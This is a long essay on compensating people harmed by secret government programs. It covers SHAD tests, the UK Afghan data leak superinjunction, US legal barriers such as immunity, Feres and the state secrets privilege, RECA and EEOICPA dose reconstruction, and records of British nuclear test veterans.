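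Project 112 was a series of chemical and biological warfare tests that the Pentagon ran between 1962 and 1973. In its naval part, Shipboard Hazard and Defense (SHAD), the military released real or simulated agents around ships to see how vulnerable the ships were. Some crews did not know what was in the air. The Pentagon began publishing details in 2001, after veterans filed claims and the VA asked for information.

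By 2003 the Pentagon had identified 5,842 service members and estimated that about 350 civilians had also been exposed. It then stopped actively searching. GAO said in 2004 that the Pentagon had not exhausted its sources, and reported in 2008 that outsiders had since found about 600 more names. Congress gave the veterans access to VA medical care without requiring proof that the tests had made them ill, but no special payment. Two large studies by the National Academies, in 2007 and 2016, found no clear evidence that SHAD veterans as a group were in worse health than comparable veterans. That weakens the case for paying them all, but there is still reason to tell them, because they can't give their doctors a complete history without knowing what they were exposed to.

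### The Afghan leak, where secrecy was meant to protect the victims

In these American cases, secrecy mainly served the government. The British government had a better argument for secrecy in 2023, when it concealed a leak from the people whose lives the leak might have endangered.

In February 2022 a British soldier emailed a spreadsheet without realizing that it contained the details of nearly 19,000 Afghans who had applied to move to Britain. Many had applied because they had worked with British forces and feared the Taliban. The Ministry of Defence learned of the leak in August 2023, when someone posted part of the data on Facebook. On 1 September the High Court in London issued a superinjunction, an order that forbade anyone to reveal the leak or the order itself. It lasted until 15 July 2025.

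The case for silence was that the Taliban might not know the spreadsheet existed, and announcing the leak could send them looking for it before Britain had moved the people most at risk. In April 2024 the government opened a secret relocation route for some of them. By the time the order ended, about 4,500 people, including family members, had reached Britain or were on their way.

The case for telling people was strongest for everyone else on the list, because Britain was not going to evacuate most of them, and people who don't know about a leak can't decide to change their phone number, move house or leave the country. The secrecy also kept Parliament and the press from examining a very expensive program. Mr Justice Chamberlain, who oversaw the case, decided in May 2024 that the order should end, but the Court of Appeal kept it in place. When he later lifted it, he said it had shut down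 the ordinary mechanisms of democratic accountability.

The government's estimate of the danger changed. The new defence secretary had asked Paul Rimmer, a retired official, to review the policy. Rimmer reported in 2025 that the Taliban already had other ways to identify their former opponents, and he thought they were unlikely to target someone merely for being in the spreadsheet. He also suggested that the secret relocation scheme and the superinjunction might have made the data seem more valuable. Bostrom's term for this is an attention hazard, where drawing attention to information, even by trying to suppress it, makes harm more likely.

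Rimmer's conclusion does not settle how much harm the leak did. In evidence to a parliamentary inquiry that October, researchers reported that 49 of the affected Afghans they had surveyed said a relative or colleague had been killed because of the leak. Those accounts are hard to verify, and the respondents may not be typical. Even so, it is hard to be confident that a list of this kind endangered nobody.

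The ministry estimated that the secret route and related relocations would cost about £850 million. In September 2025 the National Audit Office, which checks British public spending, reported that the ministry had not provided enough evidence for it to be confident in that figure. The estimate also left out legal costs and compensation.

The ministry said in 2025 that it would not offer payments proactively and would defend itself against claims. One law firm said it represented about 1,000 claimants. The review that ended the secrecy also gave the ministry a defense, because if the Taliban had other sources, a claimant may struggle to prove that they found him through the spreadsheet. After a smaller leak in 2021, when staff exposed the email addresses of 265 Afghans, the ministry did agree to pay those people up to £4,000 each.

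A few months of silence while the government evacuated people was defensible, but almost two years was much harder to justify, particularly for people it never planned to move. A better order would have required a separate decision about each group on the list and expired on a fixed date unless the government produced new evidence of danger.

### How much to tell

Some people may prefer not to know. The 1995 committee pointed out that a notice can cause anxiety, lead to risky or inaccurate medical tests, and affect how friends, employers and insurers treat the recipient. It therefore recommended notifying subjects for health purposes only if two conditions held. First, the experiment had added at least 1 in 1,000 to their remaining lifetime risk of fatal cancer and raised the risk for the affected organ by more than 10%. Second, finding the cancer early would have a medical benefit. The committee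 acknowledged that the risk level was arbitrary. None of the subjects it reviewed met both conditions.

Many subjects and their families objected. They thought the government owed notice to everyone it had wronged, and they did not trust it to judge who would benefit. The government partly accepted their objections, agreeing to notify identified subjects who asked and those who were likely to qualify for compensation. It would also consider notifying people where the risk was uncertain and investigating it required contacting them. Notifying those likely to qualify for compensation matters most for redress, because people can't claim for a harm they don't know about.

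By default, the people harmed should get a **full explanation** of what happened and when, who was responsible, how it may affect them and how to claim compensation. The Energy Department notified the subjects of the plutonium and uranium experiments, or their next of kin, when it could find them. For most other experiments it had no names, so it publicized the research and invited people to ask. By December 1996 it had answered more than 20,000 requests for information and researched 3,000 individual cases. Publicizing the research lets people choose whether to find out, but it misses anyone who has no reason to suspect they were involved.

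**A warning without the cause** gives people only instructions. Britain might have told Afghan applicants to change their phone numbers and avoid their old addresses without mentioning a spreadsheet, though a message to thousands of people could itself have revealed the leak. An AI developer could tell a hacked organization to replace its passwords and check its logs for certain dates, and explain the agents' method after engineers had fixed the weakness. But people may ignore a warning they don't understand, and it doesn't give them enough information to file a claim. The sender should preserve the full record, set a date for disclosing the rest, and agree not to count the intervening time against a claimant.

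**Medical screening without explanation** is harder to defend. In 1973 researchers brought in Elmer Allen, one of the eighteen plutonium patients, for a follow-up study that included two weeks of tests in Rochester, New York. He didn't know what it was for. His wife, Fredna, told the Texas Observer (1994) that she "just thought it was a nice trip". The researchers got their data, but Allen still didn't know he might have a claim. Such screening could be justified if a disease is treatable, the danger is urgent and the cause can't be disclosed. Even then, the doctors should explain the risks of the tests and say that they are withholding something.

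**Notice to a trusted representative** is the best option when the victim can't safely receive the whole explanation. A doctor or lawyer with access to the secret could read the file, advise the victim on treatment and pursue the claim. Clinton's order on weapons workers gave secret exposure data to the officials who estimated doses, and some VA staff can check the classified missions of veterans whose records are data-masked to hide where they served. But both groups work for the government that may have to pay. Victims should be able to choose their own representative from a list of people who already have clearance, given how little the radiation subjects trusted the government to decide what they should know. The representative should owe loyalty to the victim.

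## Why the courts rarely pay for secret harms

People who learn that a government program injured them can sue, but in the United States they have usually lost. They face five barriers, in roughly this order: the government is immune from many suits, service members can't sue it for injuries connected with their service, claims expire, claimants have to prove what caused their illness, and the government can withhold secret evidence. The downwinders and the uranium miners lost because the government was immune, and by then it had already released many of the documents.

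### Immunity for policy choices

Nobody can sue the US government without its consent. Congress gave general consent in the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, which makes the government liable for its employees' negligence much as a private employer would be. But the act excludes claims based on a "discretionary function", meaning a decision the law leaves to an official's judgment, even if the official abused that judgment. Congress wanted to stop judges from second-guessing policy through damages suits.

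Courts now apply this exception in two steps, as the Tenth Circuit (1997), a federal appeals court, has explained. They first ask whether the employee had a choice, and then whether it was the kind of choice that rests on public policy. An employee bound by a specific rule has no choice, so the government can be liable if the employee breaks it.

The downwinders tested the exception in a suit that began in August 1979 and covered 1,192 plaintiffs. The lawyers on both sides chose 24 typical claims to try first, to guide the rest. In *Allen v. United States* (1984), Judge Jenkins upheld ten of the 24 after a three-month trial. He awarded $2.56 million to the families of eight people who had died of leukemia and $100,000 to a woman who had survived thyroid cancer. The tenth claimant, who had breast cancer, died before Jenkins could set her damages.

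Jenkins accepted that the decision to explode bombs in Nevada was a protected policy choice. But he found that the staff who ran the tests had negligently failed to warn residents, measure their exposure or tell them how to reduce it, and that nobody had chosen this as a policy. He cited a secret 1953 report in which a committee of the AEC, the agency in charge, had recommended public education, prompt reports of exposure and local settlement of radiation claims, which it called "operational actions".

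To show where immunity would apply, Jenkins imagined an official who decides that the tests are urgent, knows they will hurt people, and forbids any warning. He wrote that a court could do nothing about that decision, but that Congress should compensate the victims as a matter of conscience. On this reasoning, an official who deliberately sacrifices people in secret gets more protection than one who harms them through carelessness.

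The next month the Supreme Court ruled, in a case about aircraft inspections, that immunity depends on the nature of a decision, not the rank of the person making it. That undercut Jenkins's distinction between policymakers and field staff, and in April 1987 the appeals court reversed his judgment. In *Allen v. United States*, Judge Logan (1987) noted that the plaintiffs hadn't found any instance of staff ignoring a specific AEC procedure. They argued that the government could have made better plans, which he thought was probably true but not enough to make it liable.

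Judge McKay reluctantly agreed. One of the failures Jenkins had found was a decision not to test milk samples "in order to avoid arousing public concern". McKay concluded that deciding how to inform residents without alarming them was the kind of policy choice that the exception protects. This is a serious problem for victims of secret harms, because officials who keep people uninformed can usually say they were making policy.

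The uranium miners lost for the same reason. In the 1950s the Public Health Service examined miners, many of them Navajo, to find out whether radiation was harming them. It didn't warn them of the possible danger, because it wanted the mine owners to cooperate and the miners to stay in the study. In some mines the radiation was more than a thousand times the limit the service recommended. In *Begay v. United States* (1984), a federal trial judge in Arizona found that this radiation had caused the lung cancers in the case, but that the government was immune. He wrote that the tragedy "cries for redress" and that Congress should provide it.

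In *Begay v. United States* (1985), Judge Anderson upheld the decision on appeal. He relied partly on a regulation that let the Surgeon General release research findings when he judged it in the public interest. Miners from privately owned mines in Utah lost on the same ground in *Barnson v. United States*.

Claimants do better when they can point to a broken rule. In *Prescott v. United States*, a three-judge panel refused to let government immunity end a suit by 220 Nevada Test Site workers before trial. But a worker at a secret site may not be allowed to see the safety rules, let alone show that someone broke them.

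### The bar on suits by service members

The Tort Claims Act has no general exception for soldiers. The U.S. Supreme Court created one in *Feres v. United States* (1950), which decided three cases together. One soldier had died in a barracks fire, another had died after treatment by army surgeons, and surgeons had left a towel inside a third. The Court ruled that none of the claims could proceed because the injuries were "incident to service".

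The justices reasoned that the relationship between soldiers and the government is distinctively federal, so it shouldn't depend on the injury law of whichever state a soldier is in. They also reasoned that soldiers already receive disability and death benefits. Later decisions added that lawsuits could undermine military discipline. *The Feres Doctrine, Part I* (2025) objects that none of the policy reasons for the rule appears in the text of the act. Figley (2019), a law professor who defended the decision before Congress, called it a good-faith reading of what Congress intended.

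The rule covers secret experiments too. In 1958 Master Sergeant James Stanley volunteered to test protective clothing, and the Army secretly gave him LSD. He had hallucinations and became violent at home, and his marriage ended. He learned the cause in 1975, when the Army wrote to invite him to join a follow-up study. Since *Feres* blocked an ordinary injury claim, he sued officials for violating his constitutional rights. In 1987 the Supreme Court ruled against him five to four, extending the bar to constitutional claims for damages. Congress later passed a private law for Stanley, and he received about $400,000 in 1996.

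Some veterans of the nuclear tests sued the contractors that had helped run the tests. In 1984 Congress made the United States the only defendant in such cases, which let the government use its own immunity to defeat them.

### Time limits and proof of cause

The appeals court in *Allen* decided the case on immunity alone, so it never reviewed how Jenkins had handled the next two barriers. His judgment therefore isn't binding precedent on either, but it shows how a court could adapt its rules to a harm whose cause the government hid.

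A claim under the Tort Claims Act expires two years after it "accrues". The time limit protects defendants from claims so old that memories have faded and evidence has disappeared. In 1979, the Supreme Court held in a medical case that the two years start when the person knows of the injury and its cause. The government argued that the downwinders should have known the cause of their cancers by 1977 at the latest, but also that science still couldn't show that fallout had caused them. Jenkins pointed out that this would mean expecting the plaintiffs to have known something that the government considered unknowable.

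He ruled that the time limit for filing a claim starts only when the claimant has some facts to go on, not just a suspicion. This helps people when the government has hidden the cause of their harm. But once they receive an official letter, they may have only two years to find a lawyer, gather medical evidence and file, even if the important records are still secret.

The plaintiffs also had to show that fallout had caused their cancers. Ball (1985) explained in *The Problems and Prospects of Fashioning a Remedy for Radiation Injury Plaintiffs* that people injured by radiation may be able to show only an indirect link, such as an unusual number of cases in their area. Jenkins allowed a judge to infer the cause from several facts together, mainly that the person had probably received radiation from the tests above natural background levels, had an illness of a type that radiation can cause,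 and had lived near the site between 1951 and 1962. The government could then try to disprove the link.

He reasoned that part of the burden should shift to the government because it had failed to measure individual residents' exposure and so was responsible for the gaps in the evidence. He compared this with a case in which a father and son drowned in a hotel pool that had no lifeguard. The hotel's negligence also meant that no lifeguard was there to say what had happened. This reasoning fits secret harms well.

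The rule still required evidence about each person. Sheldon Nisson lived in Washington, Utah. *Atomic Test Case* quotes his mother, Helen, as saying that people used to tell the family "to get up and watch the blasts". Doctors diagnosed Sheldon with leukemia when he was 12, and he died four months later. Jenkins upheld the claim because radiation is known to cause that type of leukemia, children are especially sensitive to it, and the illness appeared about six years after heavy fallout. The region also had a marked excess of leukemia. He rejected the claim of Daisy Prince's family because the evidence linking her lymphoma to fallout was weaker. Radiation could have caused the lymphoma, but he couldn't say that it probably had.

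Other courts have been stricter. In *In re Hanford Nuclear Reservation Litigation*, people who blamed their illnesses on a plutonium plant in Washington State sued the contractors that had run it. The contractors were liable even without negligence, but the plaintiffs had to show that they wouldn't have become ill without the plant's radiation, not just that it had contributed.

### How the defeats led to RECA

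Congress held hearings on low-level radiation in April 1979, four months before the downwinders sued, and the National Academies trace RECA at least as far back as those hearings. The campaign therefore began before the lawsuits, but losing them left Congress as the only source of compensation. McKay wrote in *Allen* that the victims' plight was "a matter for Congress", and both courts in *Begay* said much the same. The Supreme Court declined to hear the downwinders' appeal in January 1988.

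Congress has compensated victims before when the courts did not. In 1947, two shiploads of government fertilizer exploded at Texas City, killing hundreds of people. The Supreme Court ruled that the government was immune from suit, and Congress then passed a law to pay the victims.

Some of the lawyers who worked on the lawsuits also worked on the legislation. Stewart Udall, a former interior secretary, had represented both the downwinders and the Navajo miners, and he took their case to Congress. Wayne Owens, another of the downwinders' lawyers, won a seat in the House of Representatives and introduced the bill that became the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act (RECA) of 1990. The act included an apology and offered "compassionate payments" without requiring each claimant to prove what caused their illness. The word "compassionate" suggests that Congress was responding to a moral claim without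 admitting legal liability.

### How the state secrets privilege works

The state secrets privilege is the government's right to withhold evidence from a lawsuit on national security grounds. The leading case began in 1948, when a bomber crashed in Georgia while testing secret electronic equipment. The widows of three civilians on board sued the government and asked for the Air Force's accident report.

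Elsea and Liu (2022), in *The State Secrets Privilege*, explain how the dispute produced the modern rules. The trial judge ordered the Air Force to let him read the report privately. When it refused, he ruled for the widows, and an appeals court agreed. The Supreme Court reversed the decision in *United States v. Reynolds* in 1953 and set out a procedure:

1. The head of the department that controls the information must consider it personally and make a formal claim. Only the government can claim or waive the privilege.
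2. A judge decides whether there is a "reasonable danger" that disclosure would expose military matters that should stay secret for national security.
3. The more the claimant needs the evidence, the more closely the judge should examine the government's claim. But judges shouldn't insist on reading the evidence if they can decide without it.
4. If the judge accepts the claim, the protection is absolute, however badly the claimant needs the evidence.

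The Air Force had offered to let the widows question the surviving crew, so the justices upheld the privilege without reading the report. The widows later settled for $170,000, less than the trial judge had awarded them.

Decades later, the daughter of one of the dead men found the declassified report online. It described an engine fire and the plane's lack of heat shields, which the Air Force had ordered for such planes. The families said the report contained nothing about the secret equipment and accused the government of deceiving the Supreme Court. A judge dismissed their case in 2004, partly because the report might have revealed something about Air Force engineering in 1948. Even if he was right, the report contained evidence of negligence that the widows needed, and no court had read it before denying it to them.

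Courts disagree about what should happen after the government successfully claims that evidence is a state secret. Some let the case continue without the secret evidence. Others dismiss it if the claimant can no longer prove the case, if the defendant can't present a valid defense, or if any trial would risk exposing the secret. Under an older rule, from an 1876 case about a Civil War spy, a court must dismiss a suit whose whole subject is a state secret.

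An AI developer could not claim this privilege itself, but the government could intervene in a suit against the developer and claim it if the evidence would reveal classified work. The injured person might then lose without the developer having to defend its conduct.

### Groom Lake and a wiretap in Burma

In 1994 workers at the Air Force base near Groom Lake, Nevada, often called Area 51, sued the government. They said that burning hazardous waste in open pits there had made them ill. Most plaintiffs stayed anonymous, but the widows of two workers, Helen Frost and Stella Kasza, used their names. The plaintiffs relied on a waste disposal law that doesn't provide damages. They wanted the government to obey the law and to disclose what the workers had breathed, partly so that doctors could treat the survivors.

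The Secretary of the Air Force claimed the privilege, arguing that foreign intelligence services analyze air, water and soil to find out what a base is doing. If so, the list of chemicals a doctor needed could also have helped an adversary. In *Kasza v. Browner* (1998), an appeals court read the Air Force's classified explanations in private and upheld the dismissal of the workers' case. The Environmental Protection Agency inspected the base after the workers sued, but President Clinton exempted the base from any duty to publish classified findings.

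Richard Horn, a US drug enforcement agent in Burma, alleged that other American officials had illegally tapped his phone there in 1993. His case was so secret that the public docket called it "SEALED v. SEALED" (Aftergood 2006, *SEALED v. SEALED*). Horn proposed adapting the rules that let criminal courts use classified evidence safely. Judge Royce Lamberth refused, reasoning that the state secrets privilege would then no longer be absolute, and dismissed the suit in July 2004.

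An appeals court revived part of *Horn v. Huddle* in 2007. Judge Lamberth then learned that the CIA had let him believe that one defendant was still undercover years after lifting the man's cover. He found that government lawyers had committed fraud on the court and was prepared to let lawyers with security clearances on both sides use some classified information. The government settled for $3 million without admitting wrongdoing. Horn waited 15 years for the settlement, and it came only after the discovery that officials had misled a judge, which few claimants could count on.

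### The law since 2022

The Supreme Court decided two more cases in March 2022, both for the government. In *United States v. Zubaydah*, a prisoner whom the CIA had tortured wanted evidence from two of its former contractors for a criminal investigation in Poland. The court ruled that the privilege can cover information that already seems to be public, if the government has never officially confirmed or denied it. A victim therefore can't defeat the privilege just by pointing to press reports.

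In *FBI v. Fazaga*, Muslims in California alleged that the FBI had spied on them because of their religion. A surveillance law tells judges to review certain secret material privately, and the plaintiffs argued that this law replaced the state secrets privilege. The Supreme Court disagreed, but it didn't decide whether the privilege justified dismissing their claims. Under both decisions, judges still have to examine the government's claim of privilege, though they don't have to read the evidence.

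The government's best argument is that disclosure can't be undone. Judges are poorly placed to recognize when individually harmless details would together reveal a secret. Foreign partners and informants may stop cooperating if they fear an American court will expose them.

Critics reply that the government is often the defendant and benefits when evidence is kept out of court. Murphy argues in *The Chamber of Secrets* (2024) that courts now take the government's word and usually dismiss the case. That overstates what *Zubaydah* decided, but her concern about abuse is reasonable after *Reynolds* and *Horn*. Between 2008 and 2016, members of Congress introduced seven bills to make judges examine the government's secrecy claims more closely, and none passed.

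Requiring judges to read the disputed evidence would catch some false claims of secrecy at little risk, since federal judges already handle classified material in criminal cases. It would not have helped the Groom Lake workers, who lost after judges read the government's secret explanations. They needed a way for a court to decide their case without publishing the evidence.

### Closed hearings in Britain

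Britain lets judges consider secret evidence in closed hearings. Under an older rule, a judge can exclude evidence if the public interest in secrecy outweighs the needs of justice, and then neither side can use it. This sometimes hurt the government more than the claimant. In 2010, the government settled with former Guantánamo detainees who had accused it of complicity in their mistreatment. It said it couldn't defend itself without secret evidence. The next year, the UK Supreme Court ruled that judges couldn't hold closed hearings in ordinary damages cases unless Parliament authorized them, which it did in the Justice and Security Act 2013.

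The government usually asks for the closed hearing. It must show that it would otherwise have to disclose material that would damage national security, and that a closed hearing would serve the fair and effective administration of justice. If the judge agrees, a law officer appoints a special advocate, an independent lawyer with security clearance, to represent the claimant's interests.

Before reading the secret evidence, the special advocate can talk freely with the claimant. Afterward, the advocate generally needs the court's permission to discuss the case, though the claimant can still send the advocate written messages. In the closed hearing, the advocate argues for more disclosure and challenges the government's witnesses. The judge must consider ordering a summary of the evidence for the claimant, but doesn't always have to order one. The judge may also write a closed judgment that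 the claimant can't read.

The government and others applied for this procedure about ten times a year in its first five years. Sir Duncan Ouseley, a retired High Court judge, reviewed that period and concluded in a 2022 report that the system was broadly working. He also recommended better support for the advocates. But many of the advocates had told the government in 2011 that closed hearings were inherently unfair, and they complained to Ouseley about late disclosure and too little help. They also find it very hard to call their own witnesses to contradict secret evidence.

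A closed hearing would probably still be better than a dismissal for someone like a Groom Lake worker. A lawyer on the worker's side could check what had burned in the pits, and a judge could use the answer. But the worker might lose without learning why, and the lawyer would not owe them the loyalty owed to a client. The government also gains, because it can use secret evidence that the older rule would have excluded. Closed hearings don't remove the other barriers. The government won *Allen* on immunity, so a British-style hearing would not have changed the result.

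### What lawsuits have achieved

Some suits have helped claimants without ending in a judgment for damages. The *Allen* trial put newly declassified AEC memos and nearly 1,700 exhibits on the record. The Edgewood veterans won health information and medical care. A suit can lead the government to settle, as it did with Horn and the Guantánamo detainees, particularly when a trial would embarrass the government or reveal more than it wants.

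Lawsuits have also shown legislators where the law leaves people without a remedy. In 2019, after years of complaints about *Feres*, Congress let service members claim compensation for malpractice in military hospitals. They still can't sue, and the Defense Department decides the claims itself.

Legislation usually comes late for the people who brought the suits. Jenkins awarded Sheldon Nisson's family $250,000 in 1984, and the appeals court overturned the award three years later. Congress passed RECA 31 years after Sheldon died.

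## Proving that the program caused the illness, case by case

After the lawsuits failed, Congress had to decide how much proof to demand from people who applied for compensation. Under EEOICPA, the 2000 act for nuclear weapons workers, the government pays some people without requiring proof of what caused their cancer, as it does under RECA. EEOICPA calls this group the Special Exposure Cohort. The government assesses other workers with cancer individually and pays them only if radiation at work was at least as likely as not to have caused the disease.

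Doctors usually can't tell by examining a patient whether radiation caused their colon cancer, because a colon cancer caused by radiation looks like any other. Researchers can only compare groups. Suppose 1,000 people in a very large workforce would have developed colon cancer anyway, and radiation gives it to 400 more. Radiation caused 400 of the 1,400 cases, but nobody can say which ones. Each patient can claim only a 400 in 1,400 chance, or about 29%, that radiation caused their cancer.

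To work out that chance for a real worker, officials have to estimate the worker's dose and how much a dose of that size raises the risk of that cancer.

### Estimating the dose

The Labor Department receives the claim and checks the worker's employment and diagnosis. It then asks the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a federal research agency, to estimate the dose. NIOSH does this years later from records, measurements and interviews, so the process is called dose reconstruction. NIOSH follows a regulation reproduced in eCFR's *Methods for Conducting Dose Reconstruction Under the Energy Employees Occupational Illness Compensation* (2002).

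NIOSH first asks the Energy Department for the worker's radiation badge readings, urine tests and other exposure records, including any X-rays the employer required. It then interviews the claimant about the worker's tasks, any accidents, and how the plant monitored people. It accepts the claimant's account if it is reasonable, supported by substantial evidence, and not contradicted by other evidence. A widow may know little about her husband's job, so NIOSH also tries to interview his co-workers.

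The worker's own radiation readings are the best evidence if they are complete. If they aren't, NIOSH can use readings from co-workers who did similar work, or from monitors in the building. If those are missing too, it can build a model from what it knows about the process, such as which radioactive materials the plant used, in what quantity, and how easily they could escape.

A reading of zero doesn't prove that the worker received no radiation, since older tests couldn't detect small amounts. NIOSH calculates how much the worker could have taken in without the tests detecting it, and allows for this "missed dose". When it can't tell which chemical form of a material someone inhaled, it assumes the form possible at the plant that would have given the affected organ the largest dose.

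NIOSH doesn't always finish calculating a worker's dose. The Department of Health and Human Services explained in the preamble to the rule that research studies can spend years on a dose, but Congress wanted timely compensation (HHS 2002). NIOSH stops once a partial estimate is high enough for the worker to qualify, or if the worker would fall short even under worst-case assumptions. As a result, its estimates tend to be too low for some workers who win and too high for many who lose, and the department warned against using them for any purpose other than compensation.

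The claimant gets a draft report and a closing interview, which is the last chance to add evidence. The claimant then signs a form confirming that the record is complete. If the form doesn't arrive within 60 days, NIOSH may close the case. It had closed 1,018 cases for this reason by July 2026, according to *Program Update*, a presentation by the agency's compensation director (Marion-Moss, 2026).

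### From a dose to a decision

The Labor Department enters the dose, the diagnosis and some personal details into a NIOSH computer program. The law requires it to use both NIOSH's dose and NIOSH's program, according to a 2026 opinion of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. A claimant can argue that NIOSH applied its method wrongly, but the Labor Department can't substitute a different method.

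For most cancers, the program's risk figures come from studies of people who survived the atomic bombings of Japan, adjusted for American cancer rates. The program calculates the probability of causation, which is the estimated chance that the radiation, and not something else, caused the cancer:

probability of causation = radiation risk / (radiation risk + baseline risk)

The baseline risk is the general population's risk of getting that cancer. The radiation risk is the extra risk from the worker's dose. A worker needs a probability of at least 50% that radiation caused the cancer, which means the dose must have at least doubled the risk.

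Suppose the best estimate is that radiation added 0.4 times the baseline risk. The probability of causation is 0.4 / (0.4 + 1), or 28.6%, and the claim would fail.

But that estimate is uncertain, and Congress told officials to use the upper 99% limit instead. By the program's own calculation, the true value has only a 1% chance of being above that limit. If the upper limit for the added risk is 1.1 times the baseline, the probability of causation is 1.1 / (1.1 + 1), or 52.4%, and the claim succeeds. In effect, the government refuses a worker only when it is at least 99% confident that the probability of causation is below 50%.

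The calculation accounts for uncertainty about the dose, about how strongly a given dose affects cancer risk, and about whether findings from Japanese survivors apply to Americans, according to the regulation reprinted by the compliance publisher J. J. Keller (2025).

This shifts the burden of uncertainty from the worker to the government. Suppose two workers have the same best estimate, 0.4. One wore a badge every day, so the range of possible doses is narrow and the upper limit is only 0.7, which gives a probability of 41%, and the claim fails. The other had no badge. Because the employer failed to measure that worker's dose, the upper limit is 1.1 and the government pays.

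Congress probably chose such a high limit because the government had created much of the uncertainty by failing to keep adequate exposure data. HHS said that giving claimants the benefit of the doubt was consistent with what Congress intended.

The rule has also widened the list of illnesses covered. Scientists have only limited evidence that radiation causes chronic lymphocytic leukemia, but when the government proposed to cover it, its advisory board agreed, citing the 99% requirement. HHS (2012) reported that none of the seven groups that commented opposed the proposal.

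But the government also pays many people whose cancer had another cause. If the true figure in the example is 0.4, five out of every seven workers who developed the cancer after that dose would have had it anyway, and the program can't refuse them without also refusing the two whose cancer the dose caused.

### How many claims succeed, and how long they take

Most claims that reach this stage still fail. By 30 July 2026 NIOSH had completed 53,209 dose reconstructions, and Marion-Moss reported that 13,652 of them, or 26%, had led to a probability of causation of at least 50%. Many workers received small doses and the cancers are common, so a low approval rate doesn't show that the estimates are wrong.

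The law requires an advisory board of scientists, doctors and worker representatives to review NIOSH's methods and verify a reasonable sample of its dose reconstructions. NIOSH can reopen refused claims if new records or better science could substantially raise the estimated dose. An auditor can find a wrong assumption or an arithmetic mistake, but is much less likely to find an exposure that nobody recorded.

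NIOSH aims to finish a claim within five months, counted from when it receives the last information it needs. At the end of July it had 1,593 active claims and was still preparing to start on 748 of them. The Energy Department had not answered 275 requests for records, though only nine were more than 60 days old.

Claims can also be delayed for reasons unrelated to the evidence. In May 2021 NIOSH stopped reconstructing doses because of a security risk in its computer system. Cold War Patriots' *NIOSH is Returning Cancer Claims to DOL* (2022) counted 1,378 cancer claims waiting at the time. The average age of a claim peaked that October and rose again at times in 2026, when NIOSH was changing its procedures.

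### American veterans of the nuclear tests

The VA presumes that certain cancers in nuclear test veterans came from their service. Veterans with other illnesses generally need a dose estimate from the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, part of the Pentagon. The agency also prepares estimates for troops who occupied Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

Its staff use assumptions that err on the side of overestimating exposure, and NIOSH took a similar approach. The veterans' cases are usually simpler because most of their radiation came from outside the body over a short period, while a weapons worker might have inhaled or swallowed radioactive material over three or four decades.

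The weapons plant workers also have more reason than the veterans to trust the result, because NIOSH is separate from the Energy Department, which ran the plants. Veterans get their estimates from the same department that sent them to the tests, so even a generous figure may not persuade them.

### The British war pension standard

Britain has no special program for the roughly 22,000 servicemen who took part in its nuclear tests, most of them in Australia and the Pacific. They have to use the general war pension scheme, as the campaign group LABRATS complains in *Compensation for UK Nuclear Test Veterans*.

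The scheme is generous in principle because it uses a standard of "reasonable doubt", which the historians Hill and Hogg (2026) discuss in *What secret report reveals about British nuclear weapons tests*. A veteran who claims long after leaving the forces needs reliable evidence that raises a reasonable doubt about whether service caused the illness, but doesn't have to show that it probably did. The standard resembles the American 99% rule, but it has no formula, so a tribunal has to decide how much doubt is reasonable.

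The veterans have mostly lost. In a group of appeals that ended in 2016, the Ministry of Defence assumed for the sake of argument that every explosion at Christmas Island, a Pacific test site, had produced fallout there, and then estimated a dose for each claimant. The tribunal found in all but one case that the dose was too low to have caused the illness or that radiation hadn't caused it, according to a July ministerial statement in Hansard (2026), the record of Parliament.

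Critics now question what the tribunal knew. Around 2014, two employees of Britain's nuclear weapons establishment drafted a report using measurements from Christmas Island that an official 1993 summary appeared to omit. Sir Julian Lewis, a Conservative MP, told Parliament that newly revealed documents showed much more radiation than the court had been led to believe (Lewis (2026), in *Defence*). The ministry replied that the draft described only a minor increase, that the two employees thought the fallout too low to affect health, and that an outside expert had rejected the draft's conclusions in 2015. It also argued that the draft was irrelevant because the tribunal had used doses calculated on the assumption that there was fallout.

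That is a reasonable answer if the assumed doses were high enough. But the veterans would have been better able to check those doses if they had had access to the draft and the criticisms of it at the time.

More than 1,000 claimants also sued the ministry for negligence. In *Ministry of Defence v AB* in 2012, the UK Supreme Court ruled four to three that nine lead claims were too late. The majority held that the three-year time limit begins once a person reasonably believes the tests caused the injury, even if they can't yet prove it. Judge Jenkins had taken nearly the opposite view in the downwinders' case. The British majority also thought the veterans had no real prospect of proving causation.

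UK Defence Journal's *Government reviewing fallout report after nuclear test concerns* describes questions in Parliament about whether the draft report affects that ruling. The court could not have seen the draft, which dates from 2014, but the measurements in it were from the 1950s.

### Britain's missing blood tests

Veterans have spent years asking for the results of blood and urine tests, which they think could help prove that radiation harmed them. The government has given inconsistent answers about whether the results exist. In statements collected by LABRATS, the ministry said in 2018 it could find nothing to suggest that weapons staff had taken blood samples to monitor radiation. In November 2022, officials said the weapons establishment held copies of results for a small number of people. A month later, they appeared to deny this.

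A minister told Parliament in 2023 that he was "not aware" of any results withheld for national security reasons (Parallel Parliament, *Nuclear Test Veterans*, 2023). The next year the government published 151 documents that mentioned blood or urine. They came from a database of more than 28,000 records on the tests, according to a statement to the UK Parliament. Sandher-Jones told an MP that over 19,300 of those records were public by April 2026 (*Veterans*, 2026).

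The ministry then searched for the medical files and published its findings in July 2026. Air Historical Branch's *The Nuclear Test Veteran Record Discovery Exercise* describes a sample of 316 Royal Air Force personnel. The researchers found medical records for only 65 of them, and 34 of those included a blood count. Officials had destroyed six files by mistake as recently as 2023. Other staff had taken files out to process pension claims and never returned them.

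The Royal Navy's records were worse. The Navy asked for the files of 385 people and didn't get 30% of the medical records. Only 20 of the 270 it reviewed showed a blood count from before a test, although naval orders had required one for everybody at two of the main test operations.

Some men were never tested, and secrecy was part of the reason. In 1957, an RAF medical officer was having trouble arranging blood tests for men about to be exposed. He complained that the task forces were "so often cloaked in secrecy" that they were well under way before other branches heard of them.

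The ministry said it had found no evidence that anyone intentionally concealed medical records. LABRATS (2026) replied that 92% of the sampled naval files lacked required blood tests, because of negligence or a cover-up. That somewhat overstates the finding, since the orders requiring blood tests didn't cover every operation. In September a former veterans minister, Tobias Ellwood, accused the ministry of "an absolute cover-up" and said it had given him false information to present to Parliament (Wilson, 2026, *Ministry of Defence withheld information about nuclear test veterans' records, ex-minister claims*).

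The samples suggest decades of careless record keeping more than a plan to hide results. But the search was incomplete. *Nuclear test veterans' medical records were gathered by secret government lab* (Boniface, 2026) reported that scientists at Porton Down, a secret government laboratory, had collected up to 50,000 paper files that nobody had examined for the review. Concealment cannot be ruled out until those files are read.

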